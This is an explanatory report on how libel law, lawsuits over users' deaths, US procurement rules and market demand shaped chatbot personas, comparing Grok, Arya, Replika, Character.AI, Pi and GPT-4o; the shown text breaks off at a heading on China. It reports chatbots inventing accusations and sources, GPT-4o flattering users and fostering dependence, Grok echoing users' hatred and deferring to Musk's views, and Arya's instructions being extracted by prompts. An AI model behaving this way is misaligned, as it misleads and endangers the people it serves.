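Courts can make a company pay for what its chatbot wrote, and governments can pass laws, open investigations and set conditions on what they buy, whereas a bank that dislikes a chatbot's opinions can only take its business elsewhere. These pressures encourage different parts of the neutral persona. Libel law encourages caution and accurate sourcing, while lawsuits over users' deaths encourage emotional restraint. The demand for political balance comes mostly from the American government as a buyer, and it came three years after OpenAI added balance to its training guidelines.

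### False statements about real people

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI that June, as he recounts in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, and lost in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) gives the Georgia court's three separate reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

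OpenAI's warnings helped its case. Riehl had seen several of them, knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so here. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes the court's view that OpenAI had made substantial efforts to avoid such errors and to warn users about them. Walters argued that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. The court disagreed, because that standard would prevent even the most careful company from offering a language model.

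AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that this outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. The outcome also gives them a legal reason to keep an assistant that hedges. But Goldman calls the case so weak that it settles little, and Tedone expects warnings to protect companies less as people come to trust chatbots more.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, has a stronger claim. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, it sued Google on 11 March 2025 because AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. No government had ever sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River is apparently not a public figure, which makes fault easier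 to prove, and that it can point to lost business, including a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court.

Wolf River also alleges that Google cited numerous sources for the claim and that none of them contained it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that such unsupported citations were common. In a libel case, these citations become evidence against the company. James Keene, an author who is also suing Google, alleges that an AI Overview said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although Wikipedia did not say this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Neither plaintiff has proved these allegations.

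Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta, complaining that its chatbot had placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He also sued Google. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. A complaint about a factual error thus gave an activist from one political side a say in how Meta handles politics.

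Google fought Starbuck's suit, but in July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss it. The ruling, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), lists 22 statements by Google's AI from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Starbuck says the AI also made up its sources. Google had relied on its warnings and on the Walters ruling, but the judge replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown which warnings Google's users saw. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. A general warning may count for less once a company knows about a particular falsehood.

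Starbuck has not won yet. At this stage, Delaware courts consider only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so the judge accepted for now the chatbot's output stating that it had given 2,843,917 people false information about him. A chatbot probably could not know such a figure.

German law looks stricter. In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. The publishers had already sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but ASIS International (2026) reports that Google had not corrected the summaries.

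A company can also respond to libel complaints by blocking its chatbot from naming certain people. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had written that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had reported the bribery. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to print his name or a few others. Blocking names protects OpenAI, but it doesn't make ChatGPT's answers more balanced or better supported by evidence.

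### Text that no user wrote

American websites are rarely liable for libel in their users' posts. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a website is not legally the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a forum member falsely accuses Walters of embezzlement, Walters can sue the member but not the forum.

When ChatGPT composes the same accusation, there is no member to sue, so if the company were immune, the victim could sue no one. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that Section 230 doesn't protect a company whose program turns harmless text into an accusation, because the company has materially contributed to the wrong. In *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer likewise conclude that Section 230 doesn't protect text that an AI generates.

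Companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this defense should fail if the falsehood existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. People also build their sentences from words they have read or heard, and they are still liable for libel.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers material made with AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts a ruling that a website keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts with rulings that the website might lose that protection when AI rewrites advertisements. In March 2026, a federal court in California ruled in a case about advertisements made with Meta's AI tools. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think that Section 230 may no longer cover such material if other courts follow that decision. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence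 Update* (2026) observes that many chatbot cases don't raise the question. For example, Google made three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit, and none of them was based on Section 230.

This uncertainty gives companies a reason to have their chatbots quote sources rather than summarize them. If a chatbot reproduces a newspaper's sentence word for word, the company has a better claim to protection because the newspaper provided the information, whereas the company is responsible for any mistake the chatbot introduces by paraphrasing.

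### Bad advice and dangerous attachments

A company can be liable for a chatbot's wrong answer even if the answer links to the correct information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

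The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was trivial. But it showed every business with a chatbot that it might have to honour the chatbot's promises. An airline therefore has reason to want an accurate, somewhat dull assistant that sticks to the policy page. The decision doesn't affect whether the assistant is even-handed on political questions such as the minimum wage.

Lawsuits over users' deaths have challenged the chatbot's persona itself. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion service Character.AI, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the product's design was defective. She declined at that stage to treat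 the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design had caused Setzer's death.

General-purpose assistants soon faced similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and seven more suits followed that November, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o validated whatever users told it and encouraged them to depend on it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Whatever the courts decide, companies now have a legal reason to reduce flattery and simulated affection, even when raters and users reward them.

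California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Their operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide and must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a company that keeps its assistant businesslike has less to comply with. New York has required similar disclosures and suicide procedures since November 2025.

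In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to warn 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state laws. Their concern was mental health, but a chatbot trained to stop endorsing users' delusions may also become less likely to endorse their political views.

### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register printed as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Among its examples of the problem is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, a clear reference to Gemini. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

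- "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

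The exception in the second principle is generous enough that a company could apparently sell the government a chatbot that favours a higher minimum wage, if users could easily find this out. Companies can meet the requirement by disclosing a system prompt, a behaviour specification or test results, so the order encourages them to publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec as much as it encourages balance. It also advises restraint in regulating models sold to the public.

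The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December 2025, made the principles a required term in new contracts and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters, training that affects accuracy, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. It can also ask for features that make a model cite its sources.

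One suggested form of evidence is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic had published such a test a month earlier, so the government was partly adopting methods that the industry already used. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft required "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles but omitted the exception for partisan judgments that users can see. Systems that searched for information also had to show their sources with direct links and relevant excerpts, which would have made a common chatbot feature a contractual duty. The government could run its own tests at any time and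 keep them secret.

After industry objections, the GSA published a revised version of its proposed clause in June that was softer overall but stricter on neutrality. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would now have to "ensure" compliance. The GSA would have to reveal its tests only when it used a finding of bias to penalise a contractor. A contractor that lost its contract for bias might also have to pay for removing the system, up to a cap. This version was still a proposal, with comments due by 3 August 2026.

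Secret tests matter because the same chatbot can look partisan when it has to choose between positions and balanced when it writes essays arguing opposite sides. A company that doesn't know which method the GSA uses has to prepare for both.

The government's best-known dispute with an AI company in 2026 was over Anthropic's limits on military and surveillance uses, not political balance. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the March draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. The draft barred AI systems from refusing work because of their makers' own policies, but the GSA dropped that rule in June.

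Federal contracts bring in little money directly. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies for a dollar. The companies probably valued the access and goodwill more than the revenue, and losing that goodwill could hurt them in other ways.

State officials have also objected to particular political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, suggesting that such answers could deceive consumers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. A year earlier, five secretaries of state, who oversee elections, had complained that Grok was giving wrong ballot deadlines. xAI then had Grok direct users with election questions to an official website. Unlike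 the secretaries, who wanted a factual error corrected, Bailey was objecting to a judgment about a politician from his own party.

### Whether a government can define neutrality

Critics of the order object that a government that defines neutrality will favour its own side. The order provides some evidence for this, since it names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that should not shape a model's answers. Americans disagree about how far racism is systemic, so a chatbot that treats the idea as mere dogma is not neutral. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", and he didn't mention any right-wing equivalent in those remarks.

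Defenders can point out that the later documents are more even-handed. The budget office left out the reference to diversity when it restated the principles, and the GSA removed it in June. A buyer can also reasonably want a tool that doesn't lecture its staff, and there was a slant to correct. Stray and colleagues found that liberals liked the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's answers.

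Stray and colleagues also offer a definition of neutrality that no government has to supply. They call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer would gain approval from one side without losing it from the other. In their survey of more than 7,400 Americans, balanced answers came closest to this most often. An agency could adopt this test and publish the results. However, the definition applies only to disagreements about values, while the order also covers facts, including who won the 2020 election, on which an accurate answer contradicts the president who signed the order.

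The defence is more convincing for the written principles than for the proposed enforcement. Neither principle requires conservative answers, and the first should protect answers that state unwelcome facts. But a contractor that faces secret tests and possible termination of its contract has a reason to guess what the current administration would like to hear. Published benchmarks would reduce the risk of this kind of sycophancy towards the customer.

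### What came before 2022

In its July 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told its reviewers to seek political balance. It released ChatGPT that November. Almost all of the specific legal pressure came later.

| Legal pressure | Start | Part of the persona it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Libel law | Long before chatbots; Walters sued in June 2023 | Caution and accurate sources |
| Section 230 | 1996 | Possibly quotation rather than summary |
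| California's law on undisclosed bots | 2019 | Admitting to being a machine when selling or seeking votes |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Ruling in February 2024 | Accurate advice |
| Suits over users' deaths | October 2024 | Emotional restraint and less flattery |
| State letters about political answers | July 2025 | Avoiding partisan judgments, or at least unwelcome ones |
| Executive order on "woke AI" | July 2025 | Balance, evidence and published rules |
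| Companion-chatbot laws | November 2025 | Emotional distance and disclosure |

The 2025 order builds on one from December 2020, which called for accurate, reliable and transparent AI but did not mention political neutrality.

Worry about libel might explain some of OpenAI's early caution, even before anyone sued, but a company mainly worried about libel would hardly have released ChatGPT without having it cite sources. Libel law also gives no reason to balance the arguments about the minimum wage, because an opinion on wages defames nobody. xAI and Character Technologies sold chatbots that offered opinions and companionship under the same American laws, and in September 2025 the GSA even agreed to offer xAI's Grok to federal agencies.

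Law therefore did not create the default, but it has strengthened the persona's caution and emotional restraint and given companies more reason to check that citations are accurate. Its effect on political balance is harder to measure. Stray and colleagues write that companies responded to the 2025 order by tuning their models against neutrality tests, and Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* repeats a suggestion by Ars Technica that the timing of OpenAI's bias tests that October was no coincidence. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI had been promising to reduce political bias since February 2023.

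The larger change is that neutrality is now a condition of sale for federal contractors, and the government may interpret it differently than they do. In 2022 it was an instruction to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI could interpret it as it liked. The budget office's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. A later administration could keep the same wording in its contracts but choose different tests for neutrality.

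## Chatbots sold on opinions or companionship

Under the same American laws as OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies sold very different personas. Their products, and a few others, show whether companies could realistically have chosen something other than the neutral assistant. Almost any persona is imaginable, so the word "plausible" needs a standard. An alternative counts as plausible here if it meets four conditions:

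- Developers could build it with the methods of the time, and it kept to its character well enough to sell.
- People used it by choice.
- Someone paid for it. Customers and advertisers count, but investors don't, since they are betting on customers who may never come.
- If it failed, the failure was not inevitable, because another company selling the same persona might have avoided it.

The last condition takes the most judgement, since nobody can test whether a bankrupt company would have survived with cheaper computers. A chatbot can also meet all four conditions and still make a poor default, because a persona that delights two million subscribers may put off the next hundred million people.

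### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023 to some users of his social network, X. The company advertised Grok's "rebellious streak" and its willingness to answer questions that other chatbots rejected. But early Grok was in many ways an ordinary, cautious assistant that told jokes. Musk showed off its reply to a request for instructions on making cocaine. The reply gave the first step as getting a chemistry degree and a drug-enforcement licence, and ended by telling the user not to try it.

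Grok's politics were ordinary too. Within weeks, David Rozado tested it and found that it leaned left, like ChatGPT. Musk blamed the web text it had learned from and promised to move it closer to neutral. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, he also promoted it as the most "based" chatbot, which was hard to reconcile with that promise because "based" is slang for not caring whom you offend.

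Most of the later changes that outsiders could see were to the system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and deleted the instruction. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit and started publishing its prompts.

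On 6 July 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, but that weekend it blamed three others, which it said had come from old code that an update had reactivated for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces them on his weblog: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging.

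If xAI's account is right, the instructions about tone and engagement caused much of the harm. They made Grok match the posts around it, which reinforced any hatred users had already put into a thread. On this account, the chatbot xAI had told to be outspoken was sycophantic, and took its most shocking opinions from the people it was talking to. However, outsiders could not repeat xAI's experiments, and the company had a reason to blame the prompt rather than the model.

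Grok 4, released the day after the posts, sometimes took its opinions from Musk. When a user asked about the war in Gaza, it searched X for his posts on the subject before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, and had then looked for the company's or Musk's. To fix this, xAI added another line to the prompt, telling Grok to rely on "your independent analysis". Musk also had particular answers changed. On 10 July he apologised for one that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. The New York Times found that by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead.

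xAI offers stronger characters as options. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes the instructions for Ani, a romantic anime companion, and for a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan. A user who picks neither gets a milder Grok, and its measured slant has varied from one version and test to the next.

Grok survived the scandals. Within a week of the "MechaHitler" posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026, reported that Grok had about 117 million monthly users that March. Fortune (2026) calculates that only 1.6 per cent of them, or 1.9 million, paid for a Grok subscription, compared with roughly 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because some people get fuller access to it through an X subscription.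 Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, puts combined 2025 revenue from Grok and X subscriptions at about $365 million.

It is hard to tell how many of those people came to Grok for its opinions, because it also makes images and writes code. Its political views probably don't explain the peak in its downloads, which passed 20 million in January 2026, during an outcry over users getting it to undress people in photographs, and fell to about 8.3 million in April, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* finds that Grok is mostly building an audience of its own, many of whom soon leave. That casts doubt on Social Media Today's conclusion that only about 21 per cent of X's users try Grok, which it reached by dividing Grok's users by X's 550 million.

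Organisations have been more reluctant. Fortune cites data from the payments company Ramp that put xAI's adoption among businesses at 3 per cent, and The Next Web reports that few federal agencies took up the September 2025 agreement. This fits the argument that organisations serving people with differing politics avoid an opinionated supplier. They may also have wanted to avoid the scandals or preferred a rival's coding tools.

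### Arya and the making of a partisan chatbot

The social network Gab wrote its politics into its chatbot's instructions. Its founder, Andrew Torba, describes himself as a Christian nationalist. According to Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, Gab launched its AI service in early 2024 in response to what it called the censorship of mainstream tools, with characters that included Adolf Hitler. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default character, Arya, revealed its instructions when given prompts designed to expose them. They included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and a statement that Arya was against vaccines.

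The number of people who use Arya is unclear but probably small. In a 2022 Pew survey, about 1 per cent of American adults regularly got news from Gab. Arya also often departs from its advertised politics. In Schaul's test, half its answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

How a company gives its chatbot a political stance helps explain such lapses. The cheapest method is to write a system prompt, which takes effect immediately. But a prompt that states positions on vaccines and the Holocaust may not cover rent control or fishing quotas, and on those subjects the model relies on what it learned in training. Roose adds in *The chat-bot culture wars are here* that models don't always follow the instructions they do have. Schaul also tested Arya through its API, where Gab may have supplied different instructions from those in its app.

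Further training affects more of a model's answers. Rozado trained versions of GPT-3.5 on partisan publications, using National Review for RightWingGPT and The New Yorker for LeftWingGPT. *How Chatbots became Political* puts the total training cost at about $2,000. A campaign group could have afforded that, so cost does not explain why partisan chatbots are rare.

A chatbot can also get a slant from the sources it consults, as Grok did when it searched for Musk's posts. The company then has only loose control over the answers, because they change with the search results. A determined company would combine all three methods and test the chatbot on subjects that its prompt does not mention.

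Other companies have tried to serve the same market. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) describes Arya and another chatbot, Enoch, as products made for right-wing customers. These chatbots have labelled protests political violence while playing down violence by right-wing groups. They show that a partisan chatbot can attract some users. It is uncertain whether one can attract many, since people who want a conservative answer can get it by telling a mainstream chatbot that they are conservative, as Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment showed.

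### Replika

Companion chatbots had paying customers well before ChatGPT. Eugenia Kuyda's company Luka opened Replika to the public in 2017. Each user named a companion, which asked about their day and remembered some of what they told it. For about $70 a year, a subscriber could make it a romantic partner, and many exchanged erotic messages with it. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had two million users, of whom 250,000, or one in eight, paid. That is a far higher share than ChatGPT or Grok has reached.

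In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and the lack of a real age check. At about the same time, Luka blocked erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject or turned their users away. Users wrote on Reddit that they were grieving, and the moderators of the main forum posted suicide prevention information. In late March, Kuyda let anyone who had joined before February go back to the old version.

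The protests are better evidence of demand than the subscriber numbers. Users still had a friendly chatbot with the same name and face, but many didn't accept it as a substitute, so they had been paying for a particular character. The episode also shows a risk of selling companionship, because every company changes its models, and a change of manner that would mildly annoy someone looking up train times can feel like a bereavement to someone who believes they are in a relationship with the chatbot.

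Legal pressure changed Replika but did not shut it down. When the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, the company was still in business and had kept Replika's romantic features for adults. Luka also spent far less than the companies that train the largest models, which gave it more time to fix its mistakes.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on Google's LaMDA, which could make up a life for itself that included baking cakes. They left to found Character Technologies in 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Users talk to characters that other users have written, often based on celebrities or fiction. The replies tend to include gestures and facial expressions (CNN, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026), so they read more like scenes from a story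 than like answers.

The service grew quickly. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in March 2023, and in June 2024 it reported handling more than 20,000 requests a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives 20 million monthly users in February 2025. By the time of its bankruptcy in October 2026 it had about 12 million, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it, according to the chief executive's sworn declaration. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the declaration does not date either figure. The average may also cover only people who opened the app that day, though even then few consumer products are used for that long.

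The company earned very little from this attention. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports the declaration's computing figures, and the revenue figures come from PYMNTS and Rijo.

| Period | Average monthly computing cost | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8m | $0.6m from subscriptions (January) |
| 2025 | $10.0m | About $2.5m (July) |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0m | $5.3m (August) |

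Spread over 12 million users, the August revenue was about 44 cents per person, while computing cost about 58 cents. The company also had to pay for salaries, lawyers and marketing, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Long conversations contributed to the losses because subscribers paid $9.99 a month no matter how many messages they sent.

To try to close the gap, Character Technologies stopped developing its own large models and adapted openly available ones instead. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025, which was bringing in $2.5 million a month a year later. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes an almost uniformly hostile reaction among users to advertisements, usage limits and stricter guardrails.

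The lawsuits over users' deaths made all this harder. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. That closed the main product to some of its keenest users. Rijo interprets the declaration to mean that lawsuits and regulators also scared off investors, whose money the company needed to cover its losses.

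Accounts of the failure differ in emphasis. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), lists "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", in that order. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's court filings described the business as unsustainable even without the legal problems. The table supports that explanation, though managers may also find it easier to blame computing costs than harm to children. Revenue did not cover computing costs in any of the periods shown, including those before the first suit over a death.

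The table also suggests that the business was improving. Computing costs had halved in two years and monthly revenue had doubled in one, although the number of users had fallen. With another year or two of funding, the company might have broken even. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the buyer at the bankruptcy auction, seems to agree. It bid over $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running, without the accounts of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney, which had earlier told the company to stop using its characters, bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and other rights. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

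Character.AI went bankrupt even though the market for companion apps had grown. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the apps' mobile revenue had risen more than twelvefold in three years, to $150 million in the first quarter of 2026. At its best monthly rate, Character.AI would have earned about a tenth of that in a quarter.

### Pi

Inflection AI released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023 as a "personal intelligence" designed to be kind. Pi listened, kept its replies short and asked gentle questions. Unlike Replika, Pi did not offer romance, and unlike Character.AI it had only one character, so it came closer than either to being a warm general assistant.

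People liked Pi. On 7 March 2024 Inflection announced that it had six million monthly and one million daily users, and that an average conversation lasted 33 minutes. Twelve days later Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

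Pi was free and carried no advertising, so its users brought in almost no money to pay for the models. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion and was training models meant to rival OpenAI's, which would have required billions more. Microsoft could offer the team computers, money and an existing audience. Inflection could have charged a subscription, as Luka did for Replika, and run Pi on a cheaper model. But nobody knows how many of the six million users would have paid, and Inflection's investors were hoping for a much larger business than Replika.

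In an August 2025 essay that Willison quotes, Suleyman argued against part of what makes companions appealing. He called for AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and does not claim to have feelings. That standard would allow Pi, which was open about being a machine, but rule out Ani and most characters on Character.AI.

### Warmth inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has tested the demand for warmth on far more people than any companion company has, partly by accident. Its update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model so flattering that users posted screenshots of it calling an absurd business plan genius and applauding someone for giving up their medication. Sam Altman called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. User ratings had helped produce the flattery, so people evidently enjoyed small amounts of it. They objected once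 they saw it in other people's conversations or the model praised their own nonsense.

The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also warm, and users protested when the cooler GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. Willison read the Reddit forum where OpenAI's staff were taking questions and found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint. Some users had built their writing routines around it, and others called it a friend.

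Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, but that figure understates how attached people were to it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. If about 5 per cent of users subscribed, around 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o still did. ChatGPT had at least 800 million weekly users by then, so they may have numbered in the hundreds of thousands, more than Replika's paying subscribers in 2023. OpenAI could disappoint these users because they were a tiny part of its business, but Replika's maker, Luka, could not have done the same to its own subscribers.

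OpenAI responded mainly by letting users choose ChatGPT's manner. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025 OpenAI made the default warmer with GPT-5.1 and expanded the list of presets to include Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky and Efficient. A month later it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Users can now make ChatGPT sarcastic or effusive, but none of the presets gives it socialist or libertarian views, and OpenAI has kept objectivity as the rule for all of them.

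OpenAI was also trying to limit users' attachment. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, which would be more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Willison notes that the safety report for GPT-5.1, a friendlier model, included a new test of whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence.

Warmth and flattery are hard to separate in the conversations where people most want warmth. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to the passage that Willison quotes. The figure rose to 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. These numbers are rough, because an automatic classifier did the judging. Anthropic instructs Claude to be candid in a written description of its character,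 so even a company trying to avoid flattery seems to find it difficult on these subjects.

### Demand and the causes of failure

| Chatbot | Evidence of use | Who paid | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 117 million monthly users (2026) | 1.9 million subscribers, X's subscribers and SpaceX | Harm and scandal, but it survives |
| Arya | Unknown, probably few users | Unclear | Small audience and an unreliable stance, but it survives |
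| Replika | 2 million users (2023) | 250,000 subscribers | Law and a badly handled change, but it survived |
| Character.AI | 20 million monthly users (2025), 12 million (2026) | Subscribers and advertisers, but not enough | Cost, made worse by harm and law |
| Pi | 6 million monthly users (2024) | Investors | Cost, with almost no revenue |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT's default until August 2025 | ChatGPT's subscribers | Harm from one update, then replacement by a newer model |

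None of these products closed for lack of users. Replika meets all four conditions, and Character.AI probably does too, although its customers never paid enough to cover its costs. Pi doesn't meet the payment condition, but its owners hardly tried to charge for it. A companion was therefore a plausible persona for a chatbot, and Replika and Character.AI both offered one before ChatGPT existed.

The case that opinions can sell a chatbot is weaker than the case for companionship. Grok is popular and has revenue, but people may use it for its images, its access to X or because it is free, and xAI has struggled to make Grok's views consistent. Arya's views are its main selling point, and it seems to have few users. No large American company has sold a chatbot that matches ChatGPT in capability and price but openly takes a side, which would be a better test of demand for opinions.

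Replika and Character.AI don't show that a companion would have worked as the default for everyone, because their users had gone looking for company. A person who opens ChatGPT may want a recipe or a tax form explained. GPT-4o came closest to testing warmth on the general public. Most people moved to its successor without protest, but a small minority objected strongly. A company can serve both groups by keeping a restrained default and offering warmth as a setting, which costs far less than running a second product.

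## Chatbots in China, Korea, Japan, Russia and the Gulf

Nearly all the chatbots described so far came from American companies with American customers, critics and courts. General assistants from China and Russia mostly sound similar, which suggests that American pressures alone did not produce the neutral assistant persona. They do answer differently on subjects their governments care about. Chatbots with strong personalities became popular early in Korea and Japan, and a Saudi company advertises its chatbot's knowledge of Islamic values.

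### China's content rules

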